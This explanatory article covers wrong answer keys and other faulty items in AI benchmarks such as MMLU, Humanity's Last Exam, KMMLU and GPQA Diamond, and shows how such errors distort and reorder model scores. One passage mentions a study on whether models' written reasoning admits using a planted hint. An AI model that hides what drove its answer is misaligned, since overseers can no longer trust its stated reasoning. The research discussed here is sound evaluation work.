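3. How many options are correct? If the number is zero or more than one, that is the fault.
4. If exactly one option is correct, does the key name it? If not, the item has a wrong key.

Each item gets the label of the first step it fails. An unclear question with a wrong key therefore counts only as unclear, so the procedure may undercount wrong keys.

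The table shows the results for the whole test and for three subjects. The overall figures are estimates for MMLU's 14,042 test questions, weighted by the size of each subject. The figures for single subjects are counts out of 100.

| Fault | All of MMLU | Virology | College chemistry | Professional law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
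| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 33 | 21 | 2 |
| Any fault | 6.49% | 57 | 25 | 18 |

In virology, 33% of the keys are wrong; the often-quoted figure of 57% counts faults of every kind. Across MMLU, wrong keys make up only about a fifth of the faults. They are also very unevenly spread across subjects. The researchers found 107 wrong keys in the 5,700 questions, 54 of them in virology and college chemistry. Nine subjects, including prehistory and college physics, had no faults of any kind in their samples.

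Professional law strongly affects the overall estimate because it contains 1,534 questions, more than a tenth of the test. It accounts for about 2 of the estimate's 6.49 percentage points, and about 1.2 of the 1.54 points for items with several correct options. Both contributions are estimated from only 100 law questions, and the answers to legal questions are often debatable. The published paper also gives an error rate of "more than 9%", which seems to be left over from an earlier version that covered only 30 subjects.

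Three annotators checked the same questions in five of the subjects with many errors. Their agreement on whether a question was faulty at all, measured by kappa, was a perfect 100 for formal logic and 95 for college chemistry, but only 67 for virology and 64 for human sexuality. Some of the faults in the last two subjects are evidently a matter of opinion.

Faulty items made models that were good at virology look mediocre. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology items, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones.

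The changes in ranking are less convincing. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, rose from 16th place in virology to first, but the 16th place comes from a public leaderboard with dozens of models and the first place from a comparison of only ten. Among those ten, the model started eighth and ended tied for first with three others. Only 43 virology items were sound, so the best score (93%) and the worst (86%) differ by three questions.

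Faulty items can't explain why GPT-4's reported score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when only the sound items counted. If the model answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly, it got nine wrong, so it must have answered at least 74 of the 83 sound ones correctly, a score of at least 89%. Something else must have changed between the two measurements, such as how the model produced its answers or how a script read them.

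In professional law and formal logic, models sometimes matched the key at least as often on faulty items as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence that the models had memorised MMLU's answers during training. Memorisation would be a good explanation if the keys were wrong, but most of the faulty items in these subjects have several correct options (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic), and a model can choose the keyed one without having seen the item before.

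### Humanity's Last Exam

The selection process for Humanity's Last Exam probably increased its share of wrong keys. Phan and colleagues tried each question on leading models before submission and rejected it if the models answered correctly. This keeps the exam hard, but it can also keep questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and models match the key on 80% of the 950 sound questions and 10% of the other 50. The filter removes the matched questions, leaving 190 sound questions and 45 with a wrong key, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 19%. The share will rise whenever models match wrong keys less often than right ones.

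Human reviewers had to catch the wrong keys that remained. Each question went to several reviewers with graduate training and then to the organisers and other experts for approval. There was a five-minute limit on checking the author's written solution, which is short for a question meant to be at the frontier of human knowledge. GPQA Diamond, by contrast, includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly.

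In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, announced that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research, and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

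This is strong evidence of a problem, but 29% isn't quite a rate of wrong keys. A misleading answer may still be the best one available. Phan and colleagues also accepted questions based on unpublished research, whose answers can conflict with the literature and still be right. But comparison with the literature can also miss wrong answers that no publication contradicts.

In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues responded with an estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the exam's answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting reviewer is enough for an answer to count as disputed, the rate is 25%, which is not far from FutureHouse's figure. So a good part of the apparent conflict may come from how many experts must object before an answer counts as disputed. A dissenting expert can also be mistaken, especially on questions this hard.

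Most of the exam's questions aren't multiple-choice, so these rates mainly describe short written answers. Authors can get an answer wrong in much the same ways in both formats. But a written answer can also be incomplete or badly formatted, which is less of a problem when the model only has to choose a letter.

Zhai and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the exam. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the author's written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which drew attention to answers that strong models consistently failed to reproduce. A second group of experts then decided whether the item could stay as it was. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the faulty items, and another expert chose or combined them. The 2,500 items ended up in three groups:

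| Result | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The revised and uncertain groups make up 73% of the exam, but their items are not necessarily all faulty. The experts also corrected the written solutions, which aren't used in scoring, so an item can be in the revised group even if its question and answer had no errors. The uncertain group contains items that the available experts couldn't settle, for example because they disagreed or lacked the necessary knowledge, and many of those keys may be right.

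The published scores give a rough idea of how many revisions mattered for scoring. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set of text-only questions and 38.04 points on the items whose question or answer had changed. If its score on everything else stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation for six other models gives 24% to 29%. This is still not the rate of wrong keys, because it includes items where only the question needed repair.

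The accompanying taxonomy has 19 types of fault. Five concern the question, such as missing information or a false premise. Four concern the answer, which can be incorrect, incomplete, ambiguous or badly formatted. The other ten concern the author's solution and include circular reasoning and steps that contradict known facts. Incorrectness accounted for most of the answer faults in every subject the researchers revised, from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

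In biology and medicine, the experts judged the answer invalid in 38% of the items that failed the first stage. If items in these fields failed that stage at the exam's overall rate of 73%, about 28% of all biology and medicine items would have an invalid answer. That is close to FutureHouse's figure, although the failure rate may well differ between subjects.

### KMMLU-Redux: a Korean case

KMMLU is a Korean counterpart to MMLU, with about 35,000 questions from websites where people post old exams. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, looked for faults in its test questions and flagged 7.66% of them. They found questions that contained their own answer by searching for matching text, and used GPT-4o for the rest:

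| Fault | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording or bad grammar | 1,284 | 3.67% |
| Errors in mathematical or chemical notation | 846 | 2.42% |
| Missing information, such as a table or image | 512 | 1.46% |
| Answer given in the question | 42 | 0.11% |

None of these is a wrong key. GPT-4o's instructions covered missing references, notation and grammar, but not whether the key was correct. So although the 7.66% is close to MMLU's 6.49%, it measures something quite different. Nearly half of the flagged questions are in the wording and grammar group, which includes faults as minor as misplaced spaces between Korean syllables. A model could often still answer a question with such a fault.

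The check found that models scored much higher on questions that contained their own answer than on clean ones, and lower on the three other kinds of faulty question.

Hong and colleagues then built KMMLU-Redux, a cleaned set of 2,587 questions from 100 technical qualification exams. They used only the latest edition of each exam, to avoid outdated answers, and reviewed the questions by hand. They also removed questions that at least four of seven small models answered correctly. Like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, this step tends to keep questions with wrong keys, so the hand review had to catch them.

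For a second benchmark, KMMLU-Pro, the researchers downloaded professional licensing exams directly from government websites, which avoids errors made by people who repost exams online. They still had to convert the PDF files to text, so they used GPT-4o and had people check the result.

### Why the reported rates differ

| Audit | Reported rate | What counts | Questions checked | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
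| Gema and colleagues, MMLU | 6.49%, including 1.42% wrong keys | Any fault in the question, options or key | 100 at random from each subject | The researchers |
| FutureHouse, as reported by The Decoder | About 29% | Answers that are incorrect or misleading according to published research | Biology and chemistry in Humanity's Last Exam | People and AI |
| Phan and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | 15.4% | Experts disagree with the answer | All subjects | Experts |
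| Zhai and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | 46% revised, 28% uncertain | Any fault in the question, answer or written solution | All 2,500 | Experts, with help from models |
| Hong and colleagues, KMMLU | 7.66% | Faults in the question, but not wrong keys | The whole test set | GPT-4o and text matching |

The rates differ most in what they count as an error. Only the 1.42% for MMLU is limited to wrong keys. If you add the questions with no correct option, the key is incorrect in about 2% of MMLU questions. The other rates include unclear wording, disputed answers or faulty explanations, and cannot be reliably converted into a rate of wrong keys.

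The choice of questions matters nearly as much. The share of wrong keys in virology is more than 20 times that in MMLU as a whole. FutureHouse looked only at the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where Phan and colleagues also found more disagreement than in the exam overall. The exam consists of questions that models failed, so one would expect a higher rate of wrong keys than in MMLU even if both were written with equal care.

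Rates also depend on whether the auditor checks all the items or only the ones a model was marked wrong on. Wang and colleagues attributed 2% of GPT-4o's errors to MMLU-Pro's annotation. GPT-4o missed about 27% of the questions, so those errors make up only about 0.5% of all items. This figure also leaves out any wrong keys that GPT-4o happened to match.

Estimates also depend heavily on who judges the items. Balepur and colleagues' language models found correct answers among the distractors in 10% of MMLU items, while MMLU-Redux's human annotators found more than one correct option in only 1.54%. The two groups followed different instructions, and the human procedure removed unclear items first, but these differences probably don't explain a sixfold gap.

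Gema and colleagues tested whether language models could find the faulty items in MMLU-Redux. GPT-4o found between 20% and 38% of them, depending on the instructions and on whether it could see related passages from Wikipedia or the web. Claude 3 Opus found 84% when it had passages from the web, but it also flagged many sound items. Current models are surely better at this, but the KMMLU figure depends on GPT-4o, so it could be much too high or much too low, even for the faults it was meant to measure.

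A different difficulty with expert panels is deciding how many objections are enough to flag an item. Suppose three reviewers check every item, and each independently objects to 5% of the sound ones. If one objection is enough, the panel will flag 14% of the sound items. If two reviewers must object, it will flag less than 1%, but it will also miss errors that only one reviewer has the knowledge to spot.

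Reviewers can find wrong keys more easily when they see the models' answers, because a key that several strong models reject is worth rechecking. But they may also be too quick to accept an answer the models agree on. To try to prevent this, Zhai and colleagues treated agreement between models as a reason to check an item and left the decision to the experts.

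## How data errors change a score: the arithmetic

The effect of wrong keys on a score depends on the model. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a very strong model loses nearly five points. A model that guesses at random loses nothing on average, because a guess is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. A model that makes the same mistakes as the question writers can even gain points.

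### The score when some keys are wrong

Suppose a share $e$ of the items have a wrong key and the rest are sound. A model answers a share $a$ of the sound items correctly, and its answer matches the key on a share $b$ of the items with a wrong key. Its observed accuracy is

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

The first term counts the points the model earned, and the second counts its spurious successes. An audit can estimate $e$, and $S$ is the published score, but the equation still has two unknowns, so solving it requires an assumption about $b$.

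The simplest assumption is that nothing is special about the items with wrong keys. The model finds the true answer to a share $a$ of them too, and when it errs, it is equally likely to pick any of the incorrect options. With $k$ options, $k-1$ are incorrect and the wrong key names one of those, so

$$b = \frac{1-a}{k-1} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad S = a\left(1 - \frac{ek}{k-1}\right) + \frac{e}{k-1}$$

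A perfect model has $a = 1$ and scores $1-e$. This is the benchmark's ceiling, 95% if one key in twenty is wrong. A model that guesses has $a = 1/k$ and scores exactly $1/k$, as it would on a clean test. For any two models, the last term cancels and the gap between them shrinks:

$$S_1 - S_2 = \left(1 - \frac{ek}{k-1}\right)(a_1 - a_2)$$

With 5% wrong keys and four options, the true gap between two models' scores is multiplied by a factor of 0.933, so a gap of 10 points is measured as 9.3. At the 1.42% that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU, the factor is 0.98, which hardly matters. At the 33% they found in virology, it would be 0.56. The order of the models stays the same in each case.

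Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general result about the ceiling. They were writing about classifiers trained and tested on mislabelled data, but the mathematics carries over if you treat the options as classes. Let $p_i$ be the share of items whose true answer is $i$. Among those items, let $T_{ij}$ be the share whose key says $j$ and $C_{ij}$ the share on which the model picks $j$. The model then falls short of the ceiling by

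$$(1-e) - S = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} p_i\,(T_{ii} - T_{ij})\,C_{ij}$$

If the wrong keys are spread evenly, every bracket equals $1 - ek/(k-1)$, the model's mistakes add up to $1-a$, and the formula reduces to the one above. Even if they are spread unevenly, as long as the right answer is always a more common key than any single wrong one, no model can score above $1-e$ in the long run, and only a perfect model reaches it.

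That result is reassuring about perfect models, but less so about imperfect ones. When wrong keys are unevenly spread, the brackets differ, so some mistakes lower the score more than others. A model whose mistakes resemble the common wrong keys loses less than one that makes equally many mistakes of other kinds. The proof also assumes that, given the true answer, whether the key is wrong doesn't depend on the content of the question. Exam questions can easily violate this assumption. It is plausible when the wrong key is a typing error, but not when the writer of a trick question made the mistake the question was meant to catch.

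Labels that include errors can still be good enough for choosing between models. Chen and colleagues trained an image model on a million clothing photographs, many of them mislabelled, and then chose which version from the training run to keep. The version they chose using unreliable labels scored 69.12% on a clean test, and the one they chose using clean labels scored 68.99%. However, at about 70% accuracy, a model's own mistakes still outnumber most other sources of error.

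### Why stronger models are affected more

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option items, 50 have a wrong key. Two models take the test, one with a true accuracy of 70% and the other with a true accuracy of 98%.

| Outcome | 70% model | 98% model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound item, right answer | 665 | 931 |
| Sound item, wrong answer | 285 | 19 |
| Wrong key, right answer (spurious error) | 35 | 49 |
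| Wrong key, wrong answer that matches it (spurious success) | 5 | 0.3 |
| Wrong key, some other wrong answer | 10 | 0.7 |
| **Observed accuracy** | **67.0%** | **93.1%** |
| **Share of marked errors that are spurious** | **11%** | **71%** |

The two models have similar numbers of spurious errors, 35 and 49, but genuine errors fall from 295 to about 20. The same 50 wrong keys therefore cause about 11% of the first model's marked errors and about 70% of the second's. The share of marked errors that are spurious is $ea/(1-S)$, and it passes one half when true accuracy reaches about 95%, which on this test means an observed score of about 90%.

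Data errors also make improvements look smaller. A model whose true accuracy rises from 96% to 98% has halved its mistakes, but its observed score rises from 91.3% to 93.1%, which looks like a reduction of only about a fifth.

If you know $e$, you can run the formula backwards and estimate the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{S - e/(k-1)}{1 - ek/(k-1)}$$

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, an observed score of 93.1% corrects to 98%. If only 4% are wrong, the same score corrects to 97%, which means 50% more genuine mistakes. For scores near the top, this correction is of little use unless an audit measures the error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

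For weaker models, a rough ceiling is often enough. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished a turn, and estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. The researchers warn that a model scoring much above that would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. The estimate is uncertain because only one person listened to the 197 clips behind it, and three of that person's own labels turned out to be wrong. But the best model scored 86.13%, so even if the ceiling were off by several points, the researchers could still conclude that models have plenty of room to improve.

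### Adding items with two defensible options

Nested options, such as "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia", need a different term. Suppose a share $g$ of the items have a second defensible option. A model that knows the answer picks the keyed option with probability $q$ and the other one with probability $1-q$. Compared with a test on which it always picked the keyed one, it loses

$$g\,a\,(1-q)$$

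If a hypothetical 4% of items have this fault, and the model is right 98% of the time but chooses between the two options at random, it loses 0.04 × 0.98 × 0.5, or about 2 points. If a separate 5% of all items have wrong keys, the fault lowers the model's score from 93.1% to 91.2%.

Unlike $e$, $q$ depends on the model as well as the test. A model that follows the exam convention of choosing the most specific true option might pick the keyed option 90% of the time, while a model that reads "most likely" literally might pick it 10% of the time. With the same medical knowledge, the first would lose 0.4 points and the second 3.5. The three-point gap would come entirely from how the models interpret the question, but on a leaderboard it would look like a difference in ability.

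### How the weaker model can come out ahead

A similar thing can happen with wrong keys when $b$ differs between models. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong. Model A answers 96% of sound items correctly and matches only 2% of the wrong keys. Model B answers 93% of sound items correctly but matches 80% of the wrong keys.

$$S_A = 0.95 \times 0.96 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 91.3\%$$

$$S_B = 0.95 \times 0.93 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 92.4\%$$

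B scores about a point higher than A. B's true accuracy is at most 89.4%, because its answer is wrong whenever it matches a wrong key. If A is as accurate on the items with wrong keys as on the others, its true accuracy is 96%.

B could match 80% of the wrong keys for ordinary reasons. Its training data might include the answer key, or the same flawed textbook that the question writer learned from. B might also repeat a popular misconception that the question writer shares.

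In general, B overtakes A when

$$e\,(b_B - b_A) > (1-e)(a_A - a_B)$$

At $e = 5\%$, B outscores A only if B's advantage on the wrong keys is more than 19 times A's advantage on the sound items. If A leads by three points on the sound items, it still scores higher overall unless B matches at least 57 percentage points more of the wrong keys. If A leads by half a point, a 10-point difference puts B ahead, and leading models are often that close.

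The same wrong keys therefore affect different models' scores differently, which contradicts the common argument that they cancel out when every model takes the same test. *Lie to Me* (2026), which gave 12 models 300 MMLU questions and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, claims that noise from label errors "is constant across models and does not affect relative comparisons." The mistake matters little in that paper, because it mainly measured whether a model's written reasoning acknowledged using a planted hint, and that does not depend on the key.

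### What the error bars leave out

Many leaderboards print a margin of error next to each score. It usually comes from the standard error, which for a single run on $N$ items is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}$$

The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if someone wrote another $N$ questions in the same way. Those questions would have wrong keys at the same rate, so the margin of error is centered on the faulty score. For the 98% model on the 1,000-item test, the standard error is 0.8 points and the usual 95% interval runs from about 91.6% to 94.7%, well below the true accuracy of 98%. A longer test is in one way worse, because it narrows the interval around the wrong score.

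The reversal also passes a significance test. On 10,000 items, B leads A by about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so most researchers would report that B is significantly better.

Chen and colleagues give a similar guarantee for tests with unreliable labels. With 1,000 items, there is at most a 1% chance that the observed score overstates the long-run score by more than 4.8 points. The long-run score still measures agreement with the unreliable labels, so this guarantee doesn't limit how far the observed score can be from the model's true accuracy either.

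Running a model repeatedly doesn't correct the error from a wrong answer key. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. This averages out the model's own inconsistency, including any random choices between two defensible options, but all 16 runs are scored against the same wrong key.

Statisticians can allow for wrong labels if they know how common the errors are. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculated how many unreliably labelled items it takes to replace one perfectly labelled item, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. They assumed a known error rate and a classifier whose mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. Under the even-spread formula above, if 5% of the keys are wrong, it takes about 1.2 unreliably labelled items to replace one clean item when the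 model is right 70% of the time, and about 3.7 when it is right 98% of the time.

Lam and Stork also derived limits on the true error rate for cases where the two sets of mistakes are related. A crude version of these limits follows from counting. Wrong keys can raise or lower a score $S$ by at most $e$, so true accuracy lies between $S - e$ and $S + e$. A model that scores 93% on a test with 5% wrong keys could be anywhere from 88% to 98% accurate.

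### How experts checked GPQA

GPQA is a good test case for the idea of a ceiling because experts answered its questions before any leaderboard existed. David Rein, first author of the GPQA paper, described the process in a post for NYU. After a specialist wrote a question, a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer could then revise the question once before another specialist tried it.

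Across all the questions the team collected, these validators chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions could have been faulty. But the questions are very hard, and experts sometimes got good ones wrong. The team read all the responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had admitted or described a mistake. Counting these cases as agreements adds about 9 percentage points (a quarter of 35%), which raises agreement to 74% and lowers the possible share of faulty questions to 26%.

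The 65% expert accuracy often shown beside model scores comes from the unfiltered collection, including questions that the filter later removed, so it understates how experts do on the Diamond set. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, for example, applies the figure to the 198 Diamond questions. LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results, puts expert accuracy on Diamond at 81.3%.

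A question could enter the Diamond set if both validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. If the 81.3% is an average over both validators, about 37% of the Diamond questions entered the second way. Their quality depends partly on whether the team was right that the dissenting expert was at fault.

The filter does not guarantee that every key is correct, because experts sometimes agree with a wrong one, for instance by reaching the keyed answer for a bad reason. Rein therefore put the share of sound Diamond questions between 74% and 100%. He guessed that it was near the top of that range but stressed that nobody had measured it.

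A made-up example supports the guess, with one reservation. If 20% of the original keys are wrong, and each validator's answer matches 85% of the right keys and 20% of the wrong ones, then keeping only the questions on which both validators match the key leaves 1.4% of the remaining keys wrong. If the validators share the writers' misconceptions and match half the wrong keys, 8% of the remaining keys are wrong. Using two validators therefore protects very well against slips, but much less well against errors that people across a field tend to make.

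### Does a faulty benchmark only lose range at the top?

Rein used the agreement rate to argue that a benchmark with many mistakes can still be useful. If experts agree on 74% of the questions, then 74% is an estimate of the ceiling. On this view, improvements below 74% reflect real gains in science, and you stop comparing models above it.

The argument assumes, as he notes, that models learn to answer the good questions before they learn to match the faulty ones. Where that holds, the shrinkage formula supports his argument, since the models stay in the right order and the gaps between their scores get only a little smaller. The assumption fails in the example of models A and B, which scored 91.3% and 92.4%, well under the 95% ceiling but in the wrong order. So the ceiling is a reasonable guide to when scores stop meaning much, but scoring below it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

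Scores can rise above the ceiling because some mistakes are predictable. One GPQA physics question misuses a technical term and contains an incorrect coefficient. Yet a validator who admitted a careless mistake on it agreed with the keyed answer, and commented that a solver could have found that answer by eliminating the options that broke basic mathematical rules. A physicist who later contacted Rein could tell which option the writer meant. Models can do this too, and he argued that past the ceiling, a rising score increasingly shows that a model is getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. In the formula, $a$ is already at its maximum, so any further gain has to come from $b$.

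### GPQA Diamond scores today

Scores on GPQA Diamond are now very close to any plausible ceiling. The table compares results from Artificial Analysis, from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), and from Epoch AI's own runs, republished in LLM Reference's *GPQA*.

| Model | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI | Epoch AI's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | – | 95.8% |
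| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 50.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 30.6% | – |

Each of the 198 questions is worth about half a point, so Gemini 4 Argon misses about seven and Gemini 3.8 Flash about nine. The same model's score varies by up to a point between testers. LLM Reference gives a standard error of 1.5 points for Kimi K3, which is larger than the gap between first and fourth place among Epoch AI's runs. A couple of wrong answer keys could easily decide the order of the top models, but they would have made little difference for GPT-4o, which missed about half the questions.

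Testers have mostly stopped using GPQA. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated", meaning that the top scores leave too little room to tell models apart. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking there, dates the saturation to winter 2025, two years after GPQA came out. He considers that lifespan impressive and credits it partly to the expensive expert review.

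It is less clear how many of the 198 questions are faulty. LabIndex reports second-hand that Epoch AI estimated about 8% might be invalid. It also gives a theoretical ceiling of about 95%, which several models have since passed.

If 8% of the questions (about 16) are invalid, a model that answers all the others correctly scores 92% from them. To reach 96.4%, it must also match the key on at least 55% of the invalid questions. Under the even-spread assumption, a near-perfect model would match almost none. So either fewer than 8% are invalid, or models match the keys of invalid questions far more often than they would by chance.

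The second possibility is less strange than it sounds, because "invalid" covers badly worded questions as well as wrong keys, and the physics question shows that a badly worded question can still point clearly to its keyed answer. But a model might also match a wrong key because it has memorised the key, since the questions have been public since 2023, or because it predicts the question writer's mistake. Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.4%, so it can have lost points to faulty keys on at most about seven questions.

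Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an unsigned summary of an audit, attributes top models' apparent limit of 92–93% on GPQA Diamond to faulty questions. Scores have since risen by three or four points, so 92–93% was not a hard ceiling, though faulty questions may well have lowered those models' scores.

A statistical audit is more favourable to GPQA. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed, or 3.6%, compared with 4.6% of its full pool of 19,164 questions from various benchmarks. On the six, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones converged on an option other than the keyed answer. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so could an unusually good distractor, which GPQA's writers were trying to create. A chemist, physicist or biologist has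 to work through each question to find out which explanation is right.

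## Deciding whether one marked error is the model's or the test's

Adjudication is the expert review of a single marked error to decide whether the model, the grader or the item was at fault. The order of the checks matters, because a reviewer who already knows the key may find reasons to agree with it. A careful review could go like this:

1. Read the whole response and note which option the model chose. If it chose the keyed option and the script recorded something else, the verdict is a grader error. If the response contradicts itself or settles on nothing, the model gave no valid answer.
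2. Have an expert solve the item without seeing the key or the response. If the item lacks something the expert needs, such as an image or a unit, the verdict is a data error, and nobody can tell whether the model was right.
3. Ask the expert which options they could defend from the item as written. If there are none, the verdict is again a data error. If there is exactly one, go straight to checking the key.
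4. If there are two or more, the item is unsound, and a model that chose any of them doesn't deserve a wrong mark. Test whether one option implies the other as an answer to this stem. If the model chose one of such a pair and the key names the other, the verdict is a granularity mismatch. If neither implies the other, the item has several correct options.
5. Check the key against a source, such as a textbook or an official guideline. If the source supports the expert's option and the key names another, the verdict is a wrong key. A model that chose the expert's option was right, but one that chose some third option was wrong anyway.
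6. If the key holds up, the model made a genuine error. Only now read its reasoning, to find out whether it lacked a fact or reasoned badly.

A review can also end without a verdict. An expert may find a sound question too hard, which isn't the question's fault.

### A statistics question with a wrong key

In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 90 questions from four statistics exams. One of the exams, ACTM, is for high-school students and has 25 multiple-choice questions. Before scoring the models, the researchers rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys, both in ACTM. The answer options for question 13 list three sampling methods in order, and the key had "simple random" and "stratified" the wrong way round. Question 6 is about what kind of conclusion a study supports, and the key was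 "neither type of inference" instead of "population inference".

An invented study shows how question 6 would go through the procedure. Researchers draw a random sample of a state's students and record how long each one sleeps and what grades they get. The item asks whether the results support conclusions about the population, about cause and effect, both, or neither. A model answers "population inference", and the script records this answer correctly, so there is no grader error.

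An expert who hasn't seen the key would reason that the results apply to the state's students in general because the sample was random, but that they can't show more sleep raises grades because the researchers only observed the students. Only one option is defensible on that reasoning. CUNY's *Module 1*, an introductory text, likewise states that observational studies can answer questions about a population but don't give convincing evidence of cause and effect on their own. The key is therefore wrong, and the model's answer was right.

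The verdict would reverse if the researchers had questioned whichever students happened to walk past. They would then have had no good reason to generalise to the whole state, and "neither" would be correct. Another textbook chapter, *Study design*, also explains that you need to know how the units were selected before you can generalise from them. So the expert has to work from the stem rather than just apply the rule that observational studies answer population questions. If the stem omits how the students were chosen, the fault is missing information.

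A model that answered both miskeyed questions correctly would have lost 8 points on the 25-question ACTM. But a question that nearly every model misses doesn't always have a wrong key. McGee and colleagues found that the other questions of this kind were hard, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models hadn't seen.

### A question whose options may be nested

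The physician who read medical questions for Warner and colleagues found the question "Sho structured primi gravida has height less than", with the options 140, 145, 150 and 135 cm. The wording is probably a garbled version of "short-statured primigravida", a short woman who is pregnant for the first time. Suppose the key is 140 cm and a model answers 145 cm.

The physician couldn't work out what the question was asking, so a strict review would stop there and record a data error. An obstetrician who guessed the missing letters could continue the review. If doctors call a woman short-statured when she is under 140 cm, every such woman is also under 145 and under 150 cm, so three of the four options are true. The model's answer is a coarser version of the key, which makes this a granularity mismatch.

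However, the question writer probably wanted a definition. If the stem asked "Below what height do doctors call a woman short-statured?", the options would no longer be nested. A woman of 142 cm is short-statured if the limit is 145 cm but not if it is 140 cm, so the two answers would contradict each other and the model would be wrong. When the stem is this garbled, it is fairest to discard the mark.

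### Why the reasoning needs its own verdict

A mistake in the model's written reasoning doesn't show that its answer is wrong. If the model wrote that short stature means under 145 cm, it reasoned from a wrong fact, but its answer, "less than 145 cm", is still true under the literal reading.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how often models reach correct answers with faulty reasoning. They had three leading models write solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, all with short exact answers. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, but 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. A model can make a false step and still reach the correct answer because it remembers the answer, guesses well, or makes a second mistake that cancels the first. The share could well be higher in multiple choice, where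 guessing is easier.

A model can also reason well and still choose a wrong answer. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to Korean multiple-choice questions and found 170 in which the model had judged every option correctly but missed a word such as "not" or "except" in the question. The questions were sound, so these errors were the model's, but more knowledge of the subject wouldn't have helped. Similarly, a model might work out that a patient's pneumonia is bacterial and then choose "pneumonia". Whether or not the question asks for the type of pneumonia, the model has the medical knowledge.

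Reviewers also agree much less about where a solution first goes wrong than about whether its answer is correct. In a pilot, Yeadon and colleagues had six people review the same 18 solutions. Pairs of reviewers agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step went wrong first. In the main study, the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, so the 16% figure depends heavily on one person's judgement.

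It makes sense, then, to judge the test item before looking closely at the model's reasoning. A reviewer who starts with the reasoning may find a small flaw, conclude that the model was wrong, and never check the answer key.

### Error analyses that allow for faulty items

Many error analyses sort wrong answers into kinds of model failure and have nowhere to put a faulty question. Kim and colleagues did make room for one. They collected 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models on 7,340 questions, including questions from KMMLU-Redux and KMMLU-Pro, and had GPT-5.4 assign each a main cause:

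| Main cause | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect knowledge | 3,422 | 58.9% |
| Relevant knowledge, wrongly applied | 1,736 | 29.9% |
| Defective question | 342 | 5.9% |
| Missing or invalid answer | 262 | 4.5% |
| Missing passage, table or figure | 45 | 0.8% |

"Defective question" covers wrong keys, ambiguous or duplicate options, and typing errors. The table counts responses, so a defective question that all three models missed appears three times.

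The figure of 342 is probably too low, because GPT-5.4 was given the key and a worked solution that it had written earlier, also with access to the key. When a key was wrong, that solution supported the wrong answer.

In a check on 150 of these solutions, GPT-5.4 matched the key on 118 questions when it saw only the question and options, and on all 150 when it also saw the solution with explicit statements of the answer removed. Kim and colleagues rightly caution that this doesn't prove the solutions correct. If any of the 150 keys were wrong, their solutions led the model to the wrong answer.

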